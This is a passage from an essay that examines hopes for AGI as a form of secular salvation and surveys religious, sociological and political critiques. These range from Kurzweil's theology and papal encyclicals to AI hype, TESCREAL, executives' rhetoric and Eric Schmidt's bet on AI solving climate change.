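Scholars of religion have also studied what believers do when a prediction fails, which helps in judging forecasts about AI. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many gave up. Some of the rest decided that the date was correct but the event had taken place in heaven, where no one could see it. They later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

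The best-known study of such a failure is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood in December 1954. They wrote that its members began seeking converts only after the flood failed to come, apparently to make up for their disappointment. In a 2025 study of Festinger's archived papers, Thomas Kelly found that the group had sought converts beforehand, that most members soon abandoned the belief, and that the observers had interfered in the group. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that failure makes believers more fervent.

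People have continued to believe predictions about AI after many of the predicted dates passed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010. The computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was wrong by decades, but AI systems now do much of the intellectual work he had in mind, and anyone who rejected the idea in 1985 because the date had passed would have been more wrong than he was. People who still believe a prediction after its date has passed may be holding to a faith regardless of evidence, or they may have a reasonable expectation and be wrong only about the timing.

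One way to tell the difference is to ask, before the predicted date, what would count as failure. If Kurzweil's supporters agree now on a test for human-level AI, they cannot later decide that such AI arrived in some less visible form.

### "Not yet"

*The Cult of Kurzweil*, on the forum LessWrong, relates the singularity to an unusual theology, associated with the architect Paolo Soleri, in which God is a possible future that people have a duty to create. Kurzweil says something very similar in the documentary *Transcendent Man*, where he answers the question of whether God exists with "Well, I would say, 'not yet'" (quoted in Cannon, 2014, *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that once people and their machines have filled the universe's matter and energy with intelligence, the universe will "wake up" and become conscious,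 which is "about as close to God as I can imagine". He thinks evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, all of which people have said God has without limit, and that it will keep approaching this ideal but never reach it.

Kurzweil gives this event a very different timetable from his other forecasts. Intelligence could fill the universe by the end of the twenty-second century if future engineers find a way around the speed of light. Otherwise, it will take billions of years. A cancer cure in the 2030s does not depend on Kurzweil's God, so readers who hope for the cure can ignore that part of his account.

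The writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for people who have lost their belief in God. Kurzweil acknowledged "apparent similarities" with religion but denied that he had gone looking for a new faith. He said he began studying technological trends to time his inventions, so that they would reach the market when the parts were cheap enough, and that this work only later led him to questions about death and the purpose of life. He calls being a Singularitarian a matter of understanding rather than faith, and says the world does not need another dogma or cult.

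This answers the claim about descent well, at least in his own case, although people are not always the best judges of where their ideas come from. It is less convincing about likeness, because in the same book Kurzweil tells Bill Gates, "we need a new religion". He wants it to keep the old religions' respect for human consciousness and add the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. When Gates suggests that it will need a charismatic leader, Kurzweil says that such leaders belong to "the old model".

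Others in the same circles have tried harder to keep God out of their accounts of superintelligence. Yudkowsky once imagined a superintelligence, which he called the "Sysop", that would run the world as a systems operator runs a computer network. Singler quotes Mitchell Howe, who pointed out in his 2002 answers to common questions about the idea that the Sysop would not expect worship, had not created the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. These are large differences from the Christian God, who makes the world and saves people who could not save themselves. In Howe's account, people make the saviour and tell it what to do. They would have to design it correctly before they could rely on it, which is the problem of alignment and has no close equivalent in Christian belief.

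Cannon, a religious transhumanist, welcomes the likeness. He takes Kurzweil's success as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying out, and notes that Kurzweil became widely known as a thinker only after he began to use religious language. The timing gives this some support, but the same books also contain striking forecasts about computers, which could explain his fame equally well. Murphy (2013), in *A Transhumanist’s Journey To Becoming Gods, Angels, and Ghosts*, accepts Kurzweil's answer about God and extends it to angels and ghosts.

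### Salvation and doom

The religious comparison applies to fear of AI as well as to hope, since most apocalypses include destruction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. In a footnote, he adds that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons".

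Amodei objects to how people reason rather than to what they predict. He asks them to admit uncertainty, say precisely what kind of AI they mean, and match their proposals to the evidence. Someone who does this can still conclude that AI might kill everyone, a danger Amodei himself takes seriously. He has not always met his own standard when speaking about the benefits. His promise to investors in November 2026 was a prophecy with few of the conditions he had included in his essays.

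Warnings about advanced AI also sound like prophecy, so a critic who rejects the hope merely for that reason would have to reject the warnings too. Few critics of the AI companies would accept that, since many of the warnings come from other critics.

### An accusation or a guidepost

In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, August 2026), Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, objects to how critics use the term "secular religion". Her main example is the philosopher Émile Torres, who has attributed belief in the coming age of AI to atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion once gave people. Used like this, the term is an accusation of fraud, implying that AI's supporters pretend to follow science while secretly following a faith, and that the critic's job is to rescue the people they have fooled.

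Van Geuns thinks the comparison with religion usually obscures more than it explains, because a critic who has called the believers dupes has no further reason to ask what attracts them. She sees the same attraction in Torres's path from evangelical Christianity to atheism, then to the hope for AI and finally to campaigning against it. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru charge that the ideas behind AI have roots in eugenics. Van Geuns replies that eugenics was ordinary science in its day, so a link to it does not by itself discredit those ideas.

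Van Geuns keeps the term but calls it "not a gotcha but a guidepost". For her, a secular religion begins when people announce that one age has ended and that something new will take over its work. In 1904 Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He proposed that science take over religion's authority over politics and sex. Van Geuns finds a similar claim in Sam Altman's essay on the "intelligence age", which calls society itself a form of advanced intelligence and thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress. In her reading, their shared knowledge becomes raw material for AI models, and an intelligence that once belonged to everyone becomes a product a company owns and sells by subscription.

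This use of the term is more informative than the accusation because it leads to questions people can investigate: who says the old age is over, what is supposed to replace it, and who will own the replacement. But it depends heavily on how one reads a few manifestos. When Altman thanks his grandparents' generation, for example, he may just mean that no one invents anything alone. Van Geuns's approach also doesn't settle whether the promised age will arrive, which matters most to a patient waiting for a cure.

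### A "purely technical form" of salvation

Unlike secular critics, religious critics accept the hope for salvation but argue that AI's supporters hope for the wrong thing. Singler cites the theologian Michael Morelli, who compares devices such as chatbots to the altar "to an unknown god" that Paul found in Athens. Morelli worries that people will serve such objects without asking what stands behind them. In *Antiqua et Nova*, its January 2025 note on AI, the Vatican similarly described putting a human product in God's place as idolatry, and warned that AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible because, unlike them, it seems to speak.

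Pope Leo XIV discusses transhumanism in paragraphs 115 to 122 of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). He accepts the use of technology but rejects the expectation of salvation in a "purely technical form". He also values human limits, which transhumanists tend to regard as defects that engineering can fix.

The earlier encyclical *Spe Salvi* (2007) helps to explain this distinction. Christians had expected Christ to restore what humanity lost at the Fall, and Benedict XVI argued that Francis Bacon had, disturbingly, taught people to expect much of this from science. Noble tells nearly the same history, and Benedict used it to object to what people now hoped for. He accepted that science can do a great deal for humanity but wrote that "man is redeemed by love". He also doubted that people would want their present life to go on for ever, and distinguished such endless life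 from the eternal life that Christians hope for, which he imagined as a moment of complete fulfilment.

Benedict had another argument that does not depend on belief in God. Each generation of engineers can build on the last one's knowledge of nature, but each person has to make moral choices afresh. If some arrangement could guarantee a good world for ever, whatever people chose, they would no longer be free. This argument contradicts the sufficiency claim, at least for problems that people cause one another. A superintelligence could end all murder only if it prevented people from killing or if they all freely chose to stop, which it cannot guarantee.

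Transhumanists reply that people have often used praise for human limits to excuse avoidable suffering. Kurzweil says that a main role of traditional religion has been "deathist rationalization", meaning persuading people that death is good because they could not prevent it. Nick Bostrom made the same case in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon eats thousands of people every day and wise men say that its appetite gives life meaning. When engineers build a missile that can kill it, the king grieves for everyone who died while his advisers were defending the dragon.

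Leo does not say that sick people should accept their illness for the good of their character, though the fable is a strong reply to anyone who does. *Magnifica Humanitas* states that it is right to relieve suffering, so the Pope and Kurzweil could support the same research into Alzheimer's disease. They differ over whether death itself is a problem for engineers to solve and whether a life without limits would be a better human life.

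That disagreement is difficult to turn into a rule. Glasses correct a human limit, and popes do not object to them. Most of what people call ageing consists of particular failures in arteries, joints and brain cells, and doctors already try to treat each of them. If they succeeded with one after another, their patients might hardly age at all, even though no single treatment looked like an attempt to escape the human condition. Leo's distinction concerns what people expect from technology. If two patients took the same drug, one to play with her grandchildren and the other in the hope of never dying, only the second would be seeking salvation from it. This may be good advice for the patients, but it would not help a regulator decide whether to approve the drug.

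The transhumanist reply also doesn't answer Benedict's argument about freedom. The people in Bostrom's story have a single external enemy, a dragon, and a missile is enough to defeat it. The story works well if the dragon stands for ageing, but people who no longer aged could still cheat, oppress and kill one another, and a tyrant who never grew old might stay in power for centuries.

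## Whose interests the promise serves

A promise to end disease can raise money, attract engineers and win over politicians years before anyone is cured. Some critics of the AI companies therefore study the promise's present effects and who benefits from them. They argue that it enriches a few firms and protects them from democratic control, whether or not AI ever fulfills it.

### What a promise does before it comes true

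Sociologists who study expectations treat forecasting as something people do in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call this looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. They ask how people use a forecast and leave aside whether it is right. They draw on Harro van Lente, who described a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract. The promise attracts attention and money, guides what researchers work on, and justifies their work. Once other people have acted on it, those who made it have to deliver. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling is a well-known example. Chip makers came to plan their products around that pace, partly because each expected its rivals to keep to it.

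Brown and Michael studied animal-to-human organ transplants through interviews with researchers, officials and surgeons and group discussions with the public. Those closest to the laboratory work tended to be among the least certain that it would succeed, yet scientists made confident claims when seeking investment. Entrepreneurs gained as soon as share prices rose, while investors, patients and policymakers suffered most of the harm if the technology later failed.

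Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. Under the 2015 definition quoted in *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, it must be "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed", so one executive's vision does not qualify. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim first applied the idea to nations. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States, where the government presented itself as keeping a dangerous technology under control, with nuclear power in South Korea, where the government presented it as a means of national development. Jasanoff later extended the idea to companies and social movements, according to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*. Such a picture gives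 governments a goal and helps them justify spending on it, according to Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*.

### From promise to deregulation

AGI fits this pattern well. OpenAI promised in 2018 that AGI would benefit "all of humanity". Investment followed, with $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023 and up to $40 billion from a group led by the Japanese company SoftBank in April 2025. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the second sum the largest that any private technology start-up had raised in one round. Companies and officials gave rivalry with China as a reason to build quickly. In January 2025 President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres led by OpenAI. With government backing, AGI was by then close to an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense.

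The last step is to demand freedom from constraint. Trump replaced his predecessor's order on AI safety with one about "removing barriers" to American leadership. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety.

The promise also constrains the companies. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company that has taken money on such terms will find it hard to pause for a year of safety tests, even if its leaders want to.

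But the order of these events does not show that each one caused the next. Investors had also seen ChatGPT gain users faster than almost any earlier product, and Trump favoured deregulation in many industries that do not claim they will solve humanity's problems. A researcher would have to compare companies that sell similar products but make different promises to measure the promise's effect.

### Promises without a due date

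Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype is about a product that people expect soon, and it fades if the product disappoints. Deep hype is about a transformation of civilisation at an uncertain date, so nobody can yet check whether the people promising it were right. AGI's vague purpose also helps the hype last. A drug that fails at its one job is abandoned, but a company can always find another use for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

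Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. The company heads have given various dates for AGI's arrival, and Belsunces Gonçalves thinks changes in their forecasts often reflect funding rounds and competition.

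The evidence for this is thin. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on "a series of statements and documents" from AGI's leaders, gives no rule for choosing them, and used ChatGPT to help find some. A different selection might have supported a different conclusion. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development followed a Senate hearing in May 2023, but the letter came out that March.

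A more serious problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes from the start that AGI is not feasible. If that were true, forecasts of AGI would need some other explanation, and money is an obvious one. The theory is also very hard to contradict, because a near date counts as pressure to invest and a distant one as a way to avoid accountability. The claim about funding rounds could be tested separately, by collecting every dated forecast by the company heads and checking whether the dates move closer just before they raise money. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a forecast as early as 2011, three years before Google bought the company, giving AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028.

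### What executives write

Pérez-Urbina chose texts more systematically. The initial set was 32 texts of at least 750 words, published since 2017 by 19 people who control the funding or development of AI. Pérez-Urbina then selected two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences for signs of excessive trust in technology, which the study calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", and for how the writer responds to concerns about AI. Each label counts for one or two points per 1,000 words. If *P* is the total for statements that support the doctrine and *A* the total for statements against it, then

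adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = the smaller of *P* and *A* ÷ (*P* + *A*)

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. It supports the doctrine but includes some opposing material.

In ten of the 14 texts, the writer both predicted a near-utopia and described technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer admitted risks but then managed or excused them in a way that favoured technology. The remaining text, Andreessen's manifesto, admitted none. Five of the seven writers adhered to the doctrine more strongly in their second text than in their first. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, moved from a slight lean against the doctrine in 2020, when he argued for regulating AI, to strong support in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI moved the other way.

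The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would rise about 23 per cent of the time. Pérez-Urbina also warns that two texts by the same person may differ because they were written for different audiences.

The scoring also favours finding support for the doctrine, because admitting a risk earns one point against it while proposing a technical remedy earns two points in favour. An executive who admits in one sentence that a model could leak private data and promises in another to encrypt the data is therefore classed as a believer in technological supremacy, although encryption may be the right answer. Some writers combine great hopes with plans for laws and institutions, which Pérez-Urbina calls "Benign Techno-Optimism". But Pérez-Urbina adds that such moderation could itself be a "strategic shield" for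 the industry, and by that reasoning no text could show that its author was sincere.

Studies of this kind can show what leaders emphasise, what they leave out and how their language changes. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that they cannot establish what the leaders believe or whether readers were persuaded. They also cannot show what AI will be able to do.

### Why rescue and doom go together

The heads of AI companies often warn that their product could be catastrophic, which seems an odd way to sell it. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published by the magazine Noema in December 2025, argues that the warnings help the companies by making them seem "indispensable". His reasoning can be set out in steps:

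1. Superintelligence could save humanity or destroy it.
2. Someone will build it soon, whatever anyone else does.
3. Humanity's best chance is for a careful developer to build it first.
4. We are the careful developer.
5. Therefore investors and governments should support us and not slow us down.

The argument depends on both the story that superintelligence could rescue humanity and the story that it could destroy it. If it were safe, anyone could build it and a careful developer would have no special value. The obvious response to a technology that offered only danger would be to ban it. Together, the two stories create a role for a careful developer, which only a few rich companies can fill.

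Much depends on the second and fourth steps, and the companies judging them have a stake in the answers. O'Sullivan disputes the second step, arguing that companies and governments make superintelligence seem inevitable through their choices about funding and attention, and that other choices would lead to other futures. He may be right, but Vernor Vinge believed superintelligence was inevitable in 1993, when he had no AI company to promote, so the belief does not come only from people with something to sell.

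Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people a way to prove their identity in an age of AI. His companies therefore profit both from AI and from selling a solution to a problem that OpenAI helps to create.

O'Sullivan also thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. He points to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs, and poorly paid moderators who view violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people worry more about catastrophe but did not make them worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators and donors, who have limited time and money, may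 behave differently from the public.

His legal examples also fit the thesis poorly. He complains that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, who had to share safety information with the government. If the companies warned of doom to escape control, the warnings had the opposite effect in that case. Fear of catastrophe can make a company look important and still lead governments to restrict it. Deregulation came later, when politicians were talking about opportunity and China.

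### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres consider ideological motives as well as financial ones. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that a bundle of seven related ideologies drives the race to build AGI. They call it TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early form of transhumanism whose followers look forward to settling space and to minds very different from ours, and modern cosmism is closely related. Rationalism here means the community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence to look for ways to do the most good.

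According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* examines writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. It finds that the seven movements share members, donors and a picture of the future in which AGI brings either utopia or extinction. Gebru and Torres call these two outcomes "two sides of the same coin", much as O'Sullivan does.

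They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on anyone's ideology. Nobody can list everything a machine meant for all purposes might do, so nobody can test it properly, the way engineers can test a bridge when they know what it has to carry. This is a strong objection to calling such a machine safe in general, though testers can still look for particular dangers, such as the machine helping people make biological weapons.

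The most disputed claim is that the bundle descends from eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Part of the history is clear. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres add that a second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. They cite leading figures' remarks about intelligence and IQ, and those figures' support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence many scholars have condemned as racist.

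Supporters of the newer ideas deny the connection to eugenics. Earlier eugenicists persuaded governments to sterilise people against their will, while most transhumanists want adults to choose enhancements for themselves. This difference is important, but it does not answer the worry that people who rank human beings by intelligence may also decide whose interests count. Settling that would require examining what particular people say and do, because their movement's ancestry is weak evidence either way.

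Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a different objection, which is that the people grouped under the label don't share one ideology. Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders miss, just as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections that would stand out to a medieval peasant. But Gebru and Torres count both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and Andreessen, who regards delay as deadly, as part of the bundle, so the label can't be used to predict what someone will want done about AI. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years has reason to worry about it, whether or not they accept longtermism.

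Adam Becker criticises many of the same people in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that their belief in salvation by technology suits billionaires because it reduces every problem to a technical one, makes the growth of their companies seem morally necessary, and promises escape from all limits, including death. He also checks some of the promises against science, and his case against settling Mars does not depend on whether its promoters stand to profit. He argues that even after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, Earth would be a better place to live than Mars, so a colony there would be poor insurance against disaster.

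### Belief before the money

Self-interest cannot explain where the hope came from. I. J. Good published his claim about human survival in 1965, and Yudkowsky was a teenager with no company when he urged people to hurry towards the singularity. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, when few investors took the subject seriously. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea to the 1950s.

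Money can still explain why the belief spread. Suppose 10 out of 100 AI researchers sincerely expect AGI to transform the world, and the other 90 expect only useful software. If investors prefer the larger promise, the 10 will found most of the big companies and hire people who agree with them. Ten years later the industry will be full of believers, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. Most of the critics' evidence fits this account as well as it fits a deliberate strategy.

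Critics who dismissed the promises as hype have also been wrong about important capabilities. Belsunces Gonçalves said AGI, like nuclear fusion, was always just out of reach, and called it "almost entirely speculative". Altman's forecast that AI would produce original insights in 2026 came true in mathematics, whatever his motive.

### Telling belief from strategy

Both accounts predict that executives will praise AI in public, so public praise is not evidence for one over the other. Better evidence comes from situations where a sincere believer and a strategist would act differently.

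| Where to look | A sincere believer would | A strategist would |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Express the same hopes and fears as in public | Express doubts hidden from investors |
| Forecasts | Change them when research results change | Bring the dates forward before raising money |
| Different audiences | Tell investors and regulators the same thing | Stress rescue to one and danger to the other |
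| Costly decisions | Delay a profitable product that seems dangerous | Find that the danger is smaller than expected |
| Lobbying | Support rules that bind their own company | Praise regulation but oppose actual bills |

Some leaders, including Amodei, ask for regulation that would bind their own companies. Critics reply that rules can protect large firms from smaller competitors. A $20 million safety audit would take 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent if it earns $50 million. This criticism applies less to rules that exempt small developers.

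California's legislature passed a bill of that kind in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made those developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government, although Altman had asked the Senate a year earlier for an agency to license powerful models. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his AI company. The three companies' different responses are hard to explain if the industry has a single strategy.

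O'Sullivan's test case is the struggle at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour, most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". Profit certainly mattered, since employees held shares they could soon sell. But the board had explained its decision poorly, and someone who cared only about OpenAI's mission could also have thought the board was destroying the company.

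Private messages are better evidence of what Altman believed. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. It suggests that Altman accepted the argument that a careful developer should get there first before he had an AI company to promote, although he was writing to a possible funder. Even if he was sincere, that would not show he was right, because a person can honestly but mistakenly believe that they are the safest one to build a dangerous machine.

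## The objection that the hope displaces human responsibility

Even an honest promise from a careful company could do harm if people who hear it stop looking after their own affairs. Critics fear that people will leave to a future machine what they ought to do themselves, and that they will be worse off for it whether or not the machine is ever built.

"Responsibility" has two meanings here. A driver who runs over a cyclist is responsible in the sense of being to blame for it. The parents of a newborn have done nothing wrong, but they are responsible for making sure the child is fed. Philosophers call this second kind forward-looking responsibility. People can have it for problems they did not cause, and someone who is to blame for a harm may be unable to put it right.

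### Four charges

The objection combines four charges that need different evidence.

| Charge | What people do | Kind of responsibility | What would answer the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Put off work they could do now because they expect AI to do it later | Forward-looking | Signs that they keep working while they hope |
| Delegation | Hand a decision to a machine | Forward-looking before the decision, blame if it goes wrong | A person who can overrule the machine and must answer for the result |
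| Excuse | Stop blaming those at fault because AI will repair the harm | Blame | Courts and voters who still hold them to account |
| Loss of capacity | Forget how to govern themselves after AI has done it for years | Forward-looking, including that of later generations | People who keep in practice and keep the power to take over again |

A government could displace responsibility in one of these ways but not the others. It might cut its emissions on schedule and still let software sentence criminals. Postponement does most harm if AI never solves the problems left to it, whereas loss of human capacity becomes a serious danger only if AI does solve them.

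### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the classic case for a duty towards the distant future in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He distinguished responsibility for past deeds from responsibility for what still has to be done, and thought the second came from having power over something vulnerable. His model was a parent's responsibility for an infant. Modern technology had given people power over the whole living world and everyone yet to be born, so in his view their duty now extended just as far.

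His advice about forecasts follows from this:

1. Modern technology can do damage that is worldwide and permanent.
2. People cannot foresee its long-term effects nearly as well as they can cause them.
3. People may gamble with their own lives, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.
4. Therefore, when one credible forecast predicts ruin and another predicts bliss, people should give more weight to the forecast of ruin.

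People who followed Jonas would plan for the worse forecast, in which advanced AI arrives late, does not work, or acts against its makers. They would keep cutting emissions and vaccinating children, and would treat anything AI added as a bonus.

The rule is harder to follow when both choices might end in ruin. Someone who accepts the necessity claim, that humanity will not survive without advanced AI, also predicts ruin if it isn't built. Jonas thought people may stake everything to avert the greatest evil but never to win the greatest good, because they can live without it. By that standard, no promise of abundance could justify risking humanity, but a real threat of extinction might.

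Pope Leo XIV similarly worries about people who leave the future to others. He writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that most people are "watching and waiting" and "merely hoping for the best" while a few compete to shape new technologies (quoted in Opus Dei, *“Magnifica Humanitas,” Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical*, 2026).

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought a technical remedy could delay reform even when it worked. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he considered the common view that the computer had arrived "just in time" to help American banks, welfare offices and armed forces cope with their growing workloads. He replied that it had arrived in time to save those institutions from having to change. His claim is hard to test because nobody can know what reforms Americans would otherwise have made. But advocates of AI seldom discuss the possibility it raises, that making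 a bad system run smoothly also removes a reason to replace it.

### Eric Schmidt's bet

The best-known example of apparent postponement is a remark by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* reports that he made it at an energy summit on 1 October 2024, held by a think tank he funds. Someone asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still reach its climate targets.

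TechSpot quotes Schmidt as saying that the world will miss its climate targets "anyway" because "we're not organized to do it". He admitted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Marcus's transcription in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* matches this almost word for word. The headline of Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) has him saying that "we are never going to meet" the goals, which turns a forecast about present targets into a permanent one.

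Schmidt argued against limiting AI and did not tell anyone to stop cutting emissions. He also called his position a bet, which allows that it might lose. By "the problem" he may have meant climate change, as his critics assume, or only the energy needs he had just mentioned. But he used the expected failure as a reason against restraint, and he attributed that failure to a lack of organisation, not a lack of knowledge. This is the techno-salvationist diagnosis that people cannot or will not save themselves.

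The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described similar reasoning in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but he knows that if he accepts he will never get round to it, and the editor would then do better with someone else. Some philosophers think he should therefore decline, while others think he should accept because he is able to write the review. Both sides can agree that he is at fault for his laziness and cannot cite it as if it were outside his control. "We're not organized" has the same weakness when the speaker could help to organise, and Schmidt has more influence over energy and technology than almost anyone in his audience.

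The word "anyway" also suggests that a missed target makes further effort pointless. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so every tonne adds to warming whether or not the world meets a target. As a simplified example, suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If people began now and cut emissions steadily to zero over 20 years, they would emit another 400 billion tonnes (20 × 40 ÷ 2). If they waited ten years for AI, they would emit 400 billion tonnes while waiting, and AI would then have to end all emissions immediately just to match that total. If AI instead cut them steadily to zero over ten more years, half the time people would have needed, the total would be 600 billion tonnes. Only a cheap way of removing carbon dioxide from the air would offset the extra emissions.

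Schmidt has a financial interest in AI, the side he bets on. Marcus points to Schmidt's large stake in AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Schmidt also co-founded Bolt, a company that will build data centres in West Texas and power them with natural gas at first, then add renewables and eventually, it hopes, nuclear power. These interests are a reason to check his bet against other people's figures, though they do not show that he is wrong about the climate.

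### What AI emits and what it could save

Data centres' electricity use produced about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions from burning fuel, according to the International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change*. That figure covers everything data centres do, including email and video. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* puts AI systems' share at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes in 2025. The range is wide because companies disclose so little.

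The agency's latest annual outlook forecasts that emissions from data centres will grow by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). American data centres may get 60 per cent of their power from gas, while China relies on coal (Common Dreams, 2026, *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*). Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable power (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*).

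AI could also cut emissions, for example by detecting methane leaks or running heating systems more efficiently. The International Energy Agency estimates that wide use of existing applications could save 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates much larger savings from just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. The table compares the estimates in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

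| Estimate for 2035 | Added by data centres | Saved by uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, base case | about 350 | 1,400 |
| International Energy Agency, faster growth of AI | about 470 | 1,400 |
| Stern and colleagues | 400 to 1,600 | 3,200 to 5,400 |

On these figures AI could save several times what it emits, so a critic who counts only data centres' emissions leaves out the larger potential effect. But companies are already building the data centres, while the savings may never happen. The International Energy Agency warns that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure that people adopt the applications, and that their effect could be marginal. In its base case, a quarter of the potential savings would only cancel out the data centres' emissions. A 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that energy companies see a shortage of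 digital skills as their biggest barrier to using AI.

The estimates by Stern and colleagues depend even more on what people do. In the most optimistic case, 3,000 of the 5,400 million tonnes come from people eating alternatives to meat and dairy, which AI has made tastier and cheaper. These alternatives would need 27 to 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. The savings are also measured against a baseline in which governments carry out their announced climate pledges. Schmidt expects governments to fail, so he cannot simply use these figures. Even if everything went well, AI would close only 36 per cent of the gap between that baseline and an ambitious path for the three sectors.

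Both estimates leave out some ways in which AI could raise emissions. Cheaper driverless travel may draw people away from trains, and oil companies can use AI to extract more oil. The International Energy Agency's update estimates that AI could save 3 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, but that the economic growth it brings could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent.

The agency's estimate of savings excludes breakthroughs, such as a much better battery. A superintelligence might find several, so Schmidt's bet could still prove right. But governments do not have to choose between betting on AI and constraining it. The estimated savings come from existing tools, which a government could promote while requiring new data centres to run on clean power.

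### Decisions that machines should not make

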